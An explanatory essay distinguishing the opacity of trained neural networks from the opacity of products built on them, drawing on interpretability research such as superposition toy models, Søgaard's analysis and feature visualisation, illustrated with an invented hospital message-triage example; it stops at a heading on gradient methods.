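# Two black-box problems in deep learning: the trained network and the tools built on it

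## What is opaque: the network, the tool, or both

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that builds software out of large neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. In older software, a programmer would have written rules instead. Chatbots, image classifiers and translation services mostly run on neural networks. People often call these networks black boxes, meaning that anyone can see the input and the output but not why one led to the other.

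The term "black box" covers two separate problems. People may be unable to understand a network even when they have a complete copy of it. A company that sells a product built around a network may also withhold the product's instructions, data, filters and settings, so users cannot tell which part produced a result, or even which network the product runs. A method that helps with one problem can be useless for the other.

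### Networks and tools

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In one common design the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. For a unit with two inputs:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

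If a unit has inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4, its output, called its activation, is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 3) + 4 = 2. The activation changes with the input, but the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters, stay the same. Large networks also use a few other operations, none much harder to calculate than this one, but they have billions of parameters.

Training sets the network's parameters. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next example. After many rounds, the engineers usually freeze the parameters and put the network to use. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. To produce an answer, software picks a next piece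 from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nobody chose the individual parameters by hand or wrote down what each one is for.

From here on, a tool is a product or service for a particular task that contains one or more networks together with other software, data and settings. The border between network and tool is not obvious. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with anything else.

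These are roughly the network and the tool. By their rule, a standing instruction text (usually called a system prompt) lies outside the network, however strongly it shapes the output. So do a database that the tool consults and a filter that works from a fixed word list. A trained filter has its own parameters and amounts to a second network inside the tool. Activations are not a lasting part of the network or the tool, since they exist only during a calculation. The boundary matters legally. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case over the app AlienChat, in which the court placed the fault with the app's developers and not with the underlying model.

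Model opacity is the difficulty of saying why a network gives an output, even with full access to the network. Tool opacity is the difficulty of saying why a tool gives an output when the person asking cannot see its parts or how they interact. These are working labels, and the literature has no standard pair. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity", which concerns the function a network has learned, from "learning opacity", which concerns how it came to learn it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow", "standard" and "deep" opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) collects several more distinctions, including Kathleen Creel's three levels (the algorithm, its code, and the particular run on particular hardware and data) and the finer analyses of networks by Florian Boge and Anders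 Søgaard. Most of these distinctions are between kinds of model opacity. The closest to tool opacity is probably "shallow" opacity, which *Deep opacity and AI* attributes to power structures.

### Rudin's two senses and Burrell's three forms

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a similar distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she argued against using black boxes for such decisions at all. She defines a black box as either "a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend" or a proprietary function, and some are both. Deep networks tend to be black boxes because of their complexity.

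Her example of a proprietary one is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. She cites evidence that its formula is not complicated, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does. But outsiders cannot read the formula and have had to guess at it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that a fitted model can match a score while using different variables, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. Publishing the formula would settle whether race is one of its inputs.

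Her proprietary sense is narrower than tool opacity, because ownership is only one reason a person cannot see a tool's parts. A hospital might own all of a tool's software, for example, but have kept no logs. A network whose owner keeps the parameters secret also counts here as a case of tool opacity, at least at first. If the owner publishes them, the secrecy ends and any model opacity it hid becomes apparent.

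Jenna Burrell's frequently cited 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three kinds of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) defines the first, intentional concealment, as developers restricting components such as the training data to people inside an organisation. It defines the second, technical illiteracy, as a user lacking the knowledge to interpret a system's workings. The third is a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason, which Burrell ties to the scale at which algorithms operate.

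Concealment falls under tool opacity. The blog post *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a detailed account of Burrell's article, says that companies conceal how a tool works either to protect a trade secret or because they fear that people who know the rules will game them.

Scale falls mostly under model opacity, but not entirely. The same post's discussion of scale also includes code that large teams have assembled from older code and built into systems of other algorithms. This can make the tool opaque even to the people who run it, and would do so even if every network inside were simple.

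Technical illiteracy describes the reader, so it fits neither the network nor the tool. A doctor with no training in software could understand as little of a configuration file as of a file of parameters. The concept still helps define model opacity, which is the difficulty that remains for a reader who has the training. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that someone competent to understand a machine in principle may still fail in practice, because there are too many connections and weights to go through.

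Burrell wanted the forms of opacity kept apart because they call for different remedies, but her readers disagree about how easily concealment can be remedied. The 2016 post considers it the easiest form to cure, since people created it and can undo it by changing secrecy laws or appointing auditors. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) warns that concealment can be hard to remove and that removing it is sometimes undesirable, whereas explanation methods can address both illiteracy and scale. The two sources have different obstacles in view. Disclosure requires no new science, but it does require the consent of someone who may have good reasons to refuse. The obstacle with scale is scientific, because even if everyone consents, it is still unclear how well an explanation captures what the network computes.

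### Opaque to whom, and for what

Facchini and Termine start *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* from the idea that what people mean by "opaque" depends on their purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. An engineer and a nurse can therefore disagree about whether the same tool is opaque, and both can be right. The paper argues against the view, common among computer scientists, that decision trees and linear models are inherently transparent and deep networks inherently opaque.

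Their counterexample is research on human vision, where scholars regard deep networks as the more transparent option. A network shows how something built a little like a brain could process visual information without explicit rules. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, because neither describes the mechanism.

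Facchini and Termine go on to distinguish three kinds of opacity:

- Access opacity: a person cannot locate the elements that matter for a system's behaviour, or cannot work out what each one does.
- Semantic opacity: a person cannot give a meaning to the information the system has learned or to the inferences it performs. The parameters of a deep network are an example, since their values are simply the ones that minimise prediction error.
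- Link opacity: a system that scientists use to model some phenomenon gives them too little information about its causes, mechanisms or laws.

Semantic opacity falls under model opacity. Link opacity falls outside both labels because it concerns the world beyond the tool. A hospital could follow every step of a program that predicts heart attacks and still learn nothing about hearts. Access opacity spans both labels, which makes it awkward to use in practice. It covers both secret training sets and those too large to comprehend, although a disclosure agreement would help only with the secret ones. The taxonomy's main components (the training data, the training procedure and the learned model) also all concern learning, so an instruction text or a word filter has no obvious place in it.

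An older definition states exactly how opacity depends on the person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, quoted in Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, called a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. An undisclosed word filter makes a tool opaque to a nurse until the supplier sends her the list of words, so secrecy alone never makes a tool essentially opaque. Writers disagree about whether large networks are essentially opaque to human beings. Greif divides the literature partly on this question, between research on explainable AI, which treats the problem as solvable by technical means, and writers who hold that it is not.

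### A message about chest pain

In an invented example, a hospital buys a tool that ranks patients' messages by urgency. The tool contains an open-weight language model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download. The tool's software runs each message through a word filter and looks up the patient's record. It then combines a standing instruction, an extract from the record and the filtered message into a single input for the network, which returns a score from 0 to 100. The software puts messages that score 70 or more at the top of a nurse's queue and ranks the rest as low.

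One morning a patient writes that his chest has hurt since he woke up, probably from the gym, and asks for a repeat prescription. The tool ranks his message as low. At least five things could have gone wrong:

1. The network received a complete and accurate input and still returned a low score. Perhaps training left it with parameters that produce low scores whenever a patient offers a harmless explanation.
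2. The instruction text directs the network to score any request for a repeat prescription as routine.
3. The lookup fetched an out-of-date record, which lacks the patient's heart attack last spring.
4. The word filter, which the supplier added to remove obscene language, deleted the word "chest".
5. The network returned 64, and a manager had raised the cut-off from 60 to 70 the week before to shorten the queue.

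The first cause is in the network, but the other four are in the rest of the tool. A perfect understanding of the network would not reveal any of those four.

An error can also require two faults together. Suppose the record was out of date, the manager had raised the cut-off, and the network would have returned 74 with the current record. A score of 74 would have cleared the new cut-off, and the actual score of 64 would have cleared the old one, so correcting either fault would have prevented the error. The definition of tool opacity mentions how the parts interact because a list of the tool's components would not have exposed this problem without the values that passed between them that morning.

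### Three kinds of access

How far anyone can narrow down the five causes depends on what they may look at.

Query access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. A nurse with query access could send the message again without the prescription request and see whether it moves up. If it does, the cause could be the instruction text, but it could also be the network, which might score such messages lower without any instruction to do so. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that queries do not allow anyone to study input or output filters separately from the rest of a system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which argues that auditors should have at least query access, notes that the results do have the advantage of being faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

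Internal access means being able to read, and usually change, the network's parameters and activations. Casper and colleagues call this white-box access and say it allows stronger searches for failures, further training of the network, and study of its internal mechanisms. Many forms of partial access fall between query access and internal access, such as seeing the probabilities the network assigns to possible outputs. In the invented example, the language model's parameters are public, so anyone who knows which model the tool runs has internal access to it. They still could not reproduce the failure without the exact input, which includes the instruction text, the record extract and whatever the filter left of the message.

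Records access means the ability to read a tool's configuration, documentation and logs. A log of that morning would reveal a missing word or an old record within minutes. The configuration would show the new cut-off and the wording of the instruction, though somebody would have to rerun the message without the offending sentence to be sure it mattered. If the fault lay in the network, the log would show a sound input and a low score, but not why the network gave that score.

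Other papers draw these distinctions differently. Records access corresponds roughly to Casper and colleagues' outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and deployment details. According to their table of the access each technique needs, full white-box access alone is not enough to evaluate a developer's data or methods. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code in white-box access but usually excludes training data from it.

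*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to a model from information about it, then combines the two into three levels, with deeper access paired with fuller information. These levels may be convenient for negotiations between a laboratory and its outside evaluators, but they would describe the hospital's position badly, since the parameters there are public and the settings are not.

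### Either kind without the other

The table sorts cases by whether the person asking can see the tool's parts and whether a trained reader could follow the function at its core. The middle column uses simple functions in place of networks because hardly any network in commercial use is small enough to follow.

| | Core function easy to follow | Core function hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool's parts visible** | Neither kind of opacity: Rudin's three rules on age and past crimes, in a tool with published settings | Model opacity only: the message tool, for an engineer who has its settings, logs and parameters |
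| **Tool's parts hidden** | Tool opacity only: COMPAS, on Rudin's evidence | Both: the message tool, for a patient or a nurse |

The message tool appears twice because a different person is asking each time. Disclosure moves a person up a row but not across a column. Doboszewski and Elder make the related point that opacity from complexity affects all users equally. The off-diagonal cases also differ in what people have to work with. Rudin observes that when a function is complicated but public, one at least knows which variables it uses and what form it has, and can try to analyse its parts. When it is simple but secret, an outsider may not even have query access.

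In practice the two kinds of opacity are less independent than they appear in the table. Rudin notes that a rival could easily reverse-engineer a proprietary function with very few terms, so a company whose business is selling predictions has a reason to make its function complicated, even if this doesn't improve the predictions.

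## Why a network is hard to read even with full access

An engineer who has every parameter of the hospital's language model can calculate any activation in it and reproduce any score exactly, but she will still struggle to say what the numbers are for. Some of the reasons apply even to a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network with two hidden units

The function "exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units, meaning units that sit between the input and the output, can compute it:

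h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ is the amount by which that count exceeds one, and the output is the count minus twice that excess. This explains the network completely, but a file of its parameters would contain only nine numbers (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0), and few people would recognise "exclusive or" in them.

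Other sets of nine numbers compute the same function. If the engineer swaps the two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, the file becomes 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, −2, 1, 0 and every output stays the same. She could also raise h₁'s incoming weights from 1 to 10 and reduce its output weight from 1 to 0.1. When both inputs are on, h₁ is then 20 instead of 2, but the output is still (0.1 × 20) − (2 × 1) = 0. So a large weight or activation does not by itself show that a unit matters.

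A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and rescaling adds infinitely many more versions. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and for a thousand units the number of orderings has 2,568 digits. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, uses the figure to show that people may find it hard even to tell whether two networks have learned the same function. He states it for n parameters, but it holds for n units, since a unit's weights have to move with it. A parameter's position therefore has no standard meaning. If two teams train networks on the same data, they can't infer what the seventeenth unit does in one network from what the seventeenth unit does in the other.

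These symmetries are a nuisance, but they can't be the whole problem, because the "exclusive or" network has them too and is easy to follow.

### Features as directions

The small network represents "exactly one input is on" as a pattern across both hidden units (h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0), not in either unit alone. The output detects this pattern with the weights 1 and −2. This is a very small example of distributed representation, in which a feature is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

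Researchers usually describe such patterns geometrically. Two activations fix a point in a plane, and a thousand activations fix a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A feature is then a direction in that space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction and adding up the products. A unit in the next layer does the same calculation with its weights, so it can pick out such a feature in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect features to be directions, though it presents the idea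 as a hypothesis.

Elhage and colleagues have more trouble saying what a feature is. Counting any function of the input as a feature would admit odd mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical structure that a network might pick up before anyone has a concept for it. They tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and admit that this definition is slightly circular.

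Some units match a single feature, such as the units in image networks that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as responding to many unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues report that units with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also describes most units in modern language models as polysemantic, but adds that a layer can contain both kinds. The engineer might find a unit that responds strongly to the message about chest pain, but just as strongly to football results and French verbs.

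### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in two dimensions, with too few units for each colour to have its own.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations may be negative, and three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

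w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Reading feature 1 gives 1, which is correct. Reading feature 2 gives (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, although feature 2 is absent. This false reading is called interference. It does no harm here if the next step takes max(0, −0.5), which is 0.

If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are detected, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were. The scheme therefore works only when features seldom occur together. Both units are also polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Rotating the axes would not help, because a plane has room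 for only two perpendicular directions.

Layers in real networks have room for far more features. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and these interfere with each other only slightly. Most features are also rare. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that few pieces of text refer to Martin Luther King.

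### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training produces this arrangement without anyone building it in. They made artificial data in which each of n features is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the n numbers into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

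Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the network uses the same directions to store features and to read them. Training minimised the squared error between x and x′, weighting some features more than others.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A comparison network without the max function kept only as many features as it had dimensions, always the most important ones, however rare the features were.

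In the 120-degree example, the max function determines whether storing all three features is better than dropping one. The calculation assumes that the features are equally important, that exactly one is present at a time, at strength 1, and that the biases are zero. Dropping one feature gives a total squared error of 1 over the three cases. Storing all three without the max function produces six false readings of −0.5, for a total squared error of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so dropping a feature is better. With the max function, the false readings become zero, and storing all three gives no error.

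In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features to store in a single dimension. The network could ignore one feature, ignore the other, or store them in opposite directions and lose the ability to represent both at once. The best choice switched abruptly as they varied how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered, and they compare this switch to a phase change in physics. They also built a network that calculates absolute values while its features are in superposition. From this they conjecture that real networks may behave like noisy versions of much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit.

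"Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks, and suggests that the neat geometric shapes are partly a product of the toy model.

Some of that caution was justified. The features in the toy data were independent of one another, but real features are not. Snow and skis, for example, tend to appear together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that interference can help when features are correlated. A network can place features that occur together so that each strengthens the reading of the other, and still use the max function to avoid false positives. This produces clusters of related meanings and circular arrangements, which researchers had seen in real language models but could not explain with the standard picture.

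*Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a similar point with five features in three dimensions: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. The three hand-game features share one subspace, and the two coin features share another at right angles to it. Listing the five directions separately loses this grouping. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also notes that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats representing features in superposition separately from computing with them, and has a section on what it calls "the compressed-computation dispute".

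This later work doesn't remove the practical difficulty. Someone with full internal access can see every activation but needs the feature directions to interpret them, and the parameter file doesn't list those directions. Researchers train auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to try to recover them.

### Which properties make a network opaque

Superposition and interchangeable units are facts about how networks work inside, whereas Søgaard asks which general property of a network is enough to make it opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. He compares the two missing explanations to a doctor justifying a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan or by saying that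 earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

To find the source of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that everyone considers transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the opposite method, removing properties from a network until it becomes clear, because there could be several sources. A book that is hard because of both its topic and its long sentences stays hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

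He uses two transparent models. A small decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A small Naive Bayes model weighs each input separately. For film reviews, it would learn how much more common each word is in positive reviews than in negative ones, and add up the evidence from the words in a new review. His verdicts are these:

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
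|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values instead of discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output is not a weighted sum of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Contains parameters with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches of data in some order | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

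Continuity fails the test because Naive Bayes calculates with continuous probabilities. Nonlinearity fails too, because decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard adds that simple tax systems work much like the max function, with nothing due below a threshold, and that people can follow two such steps in a row. In his example, the first step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and the second turns the result, y, into 4y + 3 if y is above 15. With a little care, one can work out that the output is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above that.

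On instrumentality, he compares hidden units to shorthand such as "mass", which stands for volume times density. A decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to understand than one that splits on volume and density.

Incrementality matters because most networks end up with different parameters when trained on the same data in a different order, and engineers seldom keep a full record of the order. By this standard, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque. But training history does not affect inference-opacity. Although this is very unlikely, a network's random initial parameters could exactly match those of a trained network, and the two networks would then be equally easy or hard to read.

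The "exclusive or" network has most of these features. It is continuous and nonlinear, and nobody defined its hidden units before the calculation, yet a short paragraph explains it. If a computer had found the same nine numbers by training, the explanation of the network's outputs would be the same, although it might be impossible to say how the data led to those numbers.

### Is a huge Naive Bayes model opaque?

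The claim that size makes a model opaque is the least obvious, because it implies that even a Naive Bayes model is opaque if it has a billion parameters. Søgaard expects machine-learning researchers to object that each parameter can be checked on its own. He replies that we can explain how the model classifies a short review by saying that eight positive words outweigh four negative ones, but with thousands of words we can't hold the explanation in our heads.

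If a model scores a review by adding a fixed weight for each word, and "dull" has a weight of −0.4, then removing "dull" raises the score of any review by 0.4. A reader can work this out without looking at the other parameters. She can also rank the words by their effect, or add up the effects of all the words about acting. A network does not generally allow this, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. In the "exclusive or" network, switching on x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is on. A reader therefore can't tell how much x₁ contributes without knowing x₂, and in a large network the contribution of one input may depend on thousands of other values.

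The philosopher John Zerilli, whom Søgaard discusses, describes this difference by calling a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only piece by piece. Zerilli counts large linear models as intelligible but not fathomable, and deep networks as neither. Søgaard offers a counterexample, a rule that reports "confident" if a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Zerilli would have to call this rule unintelligible because it is nonlinear, even though it is easy to apply. Søgaard adds that one can translate networks into decision trees, so both should count as intelligible or neither should.

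These are good objections to using linearity as the dividing line, but they are weaker against the idea that some large models can be broken into pieces and others can't. Søgaard grants that the dependencies within a network add to its complexity. He also considers the objection that a network is opaque because it has all five properties at once. He replies that many networks lack some of them and that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. That supports his "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but it can't show that two models of equal size are equally opaque, and he concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

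So the claim about Naive Bayes holds if explaining a model means understanding all of it at once. For someone who wants to know why one review, or one message about chest pain, got its score, size seems to be a problem mainly when the model's parts also interact.

If size is what makes a network hard to read, as Søgaard argues, the remedy is a smaller model that approximates the large one. He sees an unavoidable trade-off in this, because the smaller the approximation, the more it leaves out or gets wrong, like a one-page summary of a long novel. Pruning doesn't get around the problem, since a network of a million parameters still has 50,000 after losing 95% of them.

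### Understanding the network and understanding the world

Scientists often want to use a network to learn about proteins, particles or diseases, not just to explain its outputs. The philosopher Florian Boge argues that understanding the network may not teach them about those subjects.

Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned from the data. Søgaard calls this distinction only loosely related to his own and doubts Boge's claim that what-opacity is unique to deep networks.

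Boge holds that the two are independent because researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. In one of his examples, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information a network's layers carried about its inputs and outputs during training. Their data were dots on a sphere that could have represented anything, so the work helped explain how the network learned, but not what it learned. In another, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek removed one physical quantity at a time from simulated particle data and watched the network's performance. For one hypothetical particle, the network could no longer pick out the signal once they removed the mass. For a variant of the particle, it lost the signal only when they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the decay products flew apart. These tests showed what the network relied on, but not how it had come to rely on it during training.

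In his argument about explanation, Boge contrasts a network's weights with the symbols in a physicist's equation for a pendulum, where one stands for friction and another for frequency. The weights stand for nothing in particular, so the network represents something about the world only through people's interpretation of its inputs and outputs. Boge uses a slightly more general form of the "exclusive or" network as one illustration. Its inputs could be the truth of two statements or the state of two components in a circuit, with the same parameters in both cases. A complete account of the nine numbers would therefore not explain why the circuit behaves as it does.

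In practice, scientists interpret networks using concepts they already have. Physicists could recognise the quantities a network had extracted from particle data because they had already defined them. Boge worries about research where no such concepts exist yet. A network that sorts unlabelled data might reveal a new kind of event that depends on a feature nobody has named, and scientists could then be unable to explain their discovery. He claims that deep learning makes this more likely than earlier methods did, not that it must happen.

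Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She thinks the model's opacity matters much less.

She starts with a model whose rule anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated. This showed only how segregation could arise from mild preferences. The model began to explain segregation in real cities when later research found some evidence that people do move for such reasons.

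Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and doctors can use the network to understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts diseases. The link here is weaker. The network did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so that the presence of a test says little. That suggests it partly follows doctors' decisions and not the disease.
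- A third network guesses from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay. Given five pictures of each person, it told a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time, and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but they also acknowledged that it used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. The link to hormones is very weak.

Since the opacity is the same but the understanding differs, Sullivan concludes that the link explains the difference. She grants that opacity does stop people from understanding the network itself, and that a model would teach them very little if they knew only its inputs and outputs.

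The comparison shows that opacity alone does not determine how much a scientist can learn. It is weaker evidence that opacity hardly matters, because judging the link often requires some idea of what the network has learned. For example, the hormone theory looks much worse once we know that the network picked up on grooming. Boge would say that the physicists in his scenario cannot gather evidence for a link when they have no concept of what it connects to.

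Sullivan accepts part of this. She thinks scientists need to check whether a network relies on something relevant, and mentions one that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She thinks they can do this well enough with approximate methods, such as maps that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Her position therefore depends on those maps being accurate.

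## Visualising what a network responds to

Sullivan relies on saliency maps, which colour each part of an input by its attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the network's output. Other methods produce pictures of a single unit or a whole layer. The methods in the table normally need internal access because they use the network's activations or its gradients, which are rates of change that software calculates from the parameters. Some other attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, can work with queries alone.

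| Method | What the user supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | A unit or group of units | An artificial image that activates it strongly |
| Two-dimensional activation map | A layer and many inputs | A plot with one point per input |
| Attention map | One input, usually a text | A grid of weights between its pieces |
| Gradient saliency | One input and one output | A score for each pixel or word |
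| Grad-CAM | One image and one class | A coarse heatmap |
| Integrated gradients | One input, one output and a baseline | A score for each pixel or word, relative to the baseline |

### Searching for the image that activates a unit

Training adjusts a network's parameters to suit the examples. Feature visualisation keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts an image to suit one unit. Software starts from random noise, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the unit's activation, makes those changes and repeats. It is looking for the image x that maximises

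a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The two-input unit from earlier has weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 4. Without a penalty, it has no best input, because raising x₁ or lowering x₂ always increases the activation. With a penalty of 0.5 × (x₁² + x₂²), the best input is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −1, the same values as the weights. So for a unit that takes pixels as input, the picture shows nothing that isn't already in the parameter file. The method is more useful for units many layers in, whose weights apply only to the outputs of other units.

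*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the version that later researchers treat as standard and applies it to the image classifier GoogLeNet. Without a penalty, the search produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate units strongly but don't look like photographs. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes this noise but also discourages genuine edges. Shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. Adding a learned model of what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the added model.

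Researchers could instead pick out the real photographs that activate a unit most. But some things often appear together in photographs, so a unit that detects snow might look like a ski detector. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimising an image to activate the unit separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it.

A single picture can still mislead. One picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several pictures, optimising them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another unit produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars, which makes it an example of the polysemantic units described earlier.

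Google Research's 2017 post announcing the *Feature Visualization* article describes a progression through GoogLeNet's layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined feature visualizations with attribution, so a user could see that the network had detected a floppy ear and how much this raised the probability of "labrador retriever".

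### Maps of activations and attention

To map a layer, researchers run many inputs through the network, record the layer's activations for each one, and plot each input as a point. The "exclusive or" network has only two hidden units, so their activations can be plotted directly. The input (0, 0) lands at (0, 0), the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both land at (1, 0), and (1, 1) lands at (2, 1). The map shows that the network does not distinguish between (0, 1) and (1, 0) from the hidden layer onwards.

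A layer of a thousand units represents each input as a point in a thousand dimensions, which software has to reduce to two for display. Principal component analysis keeps the two perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, while t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together. Choo and Liu's survey, *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018), shows handwritten digits in Embedding Projector, a program that offers both methods. A user can see which images are outliers and which digits form neighbouring clusters, and so are easy to confuse.

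Both methods discard information. Two inputs that are close together on the page may be far apart in the layer, and the distance between two t-SNE clusters often means little.

Attention maps are most common for language models. They show the weights a network uses in a calculation called attention. For each piece of a text, the network gives other pieces weights that add up to 1, multiplies the information from each by its weight, and adds up the results.

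The weights are part of the calculation, but a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution. Suppose one such step gives the word "chest" a weight of 0.7 and "gym" a weight of 0.3, and the information from each word is a single number, 0.1 for "chest" and 2 for "gym". "Chest" then adds 0.07 to the result and "gym" adds 0.6. A language model also performs many such steps in each of its many layers, and later layers can amplify or cancel the results of earlier ones. So an attention map shows where one step got its information, which may be a poor guide to why the model gave its answer.

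### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

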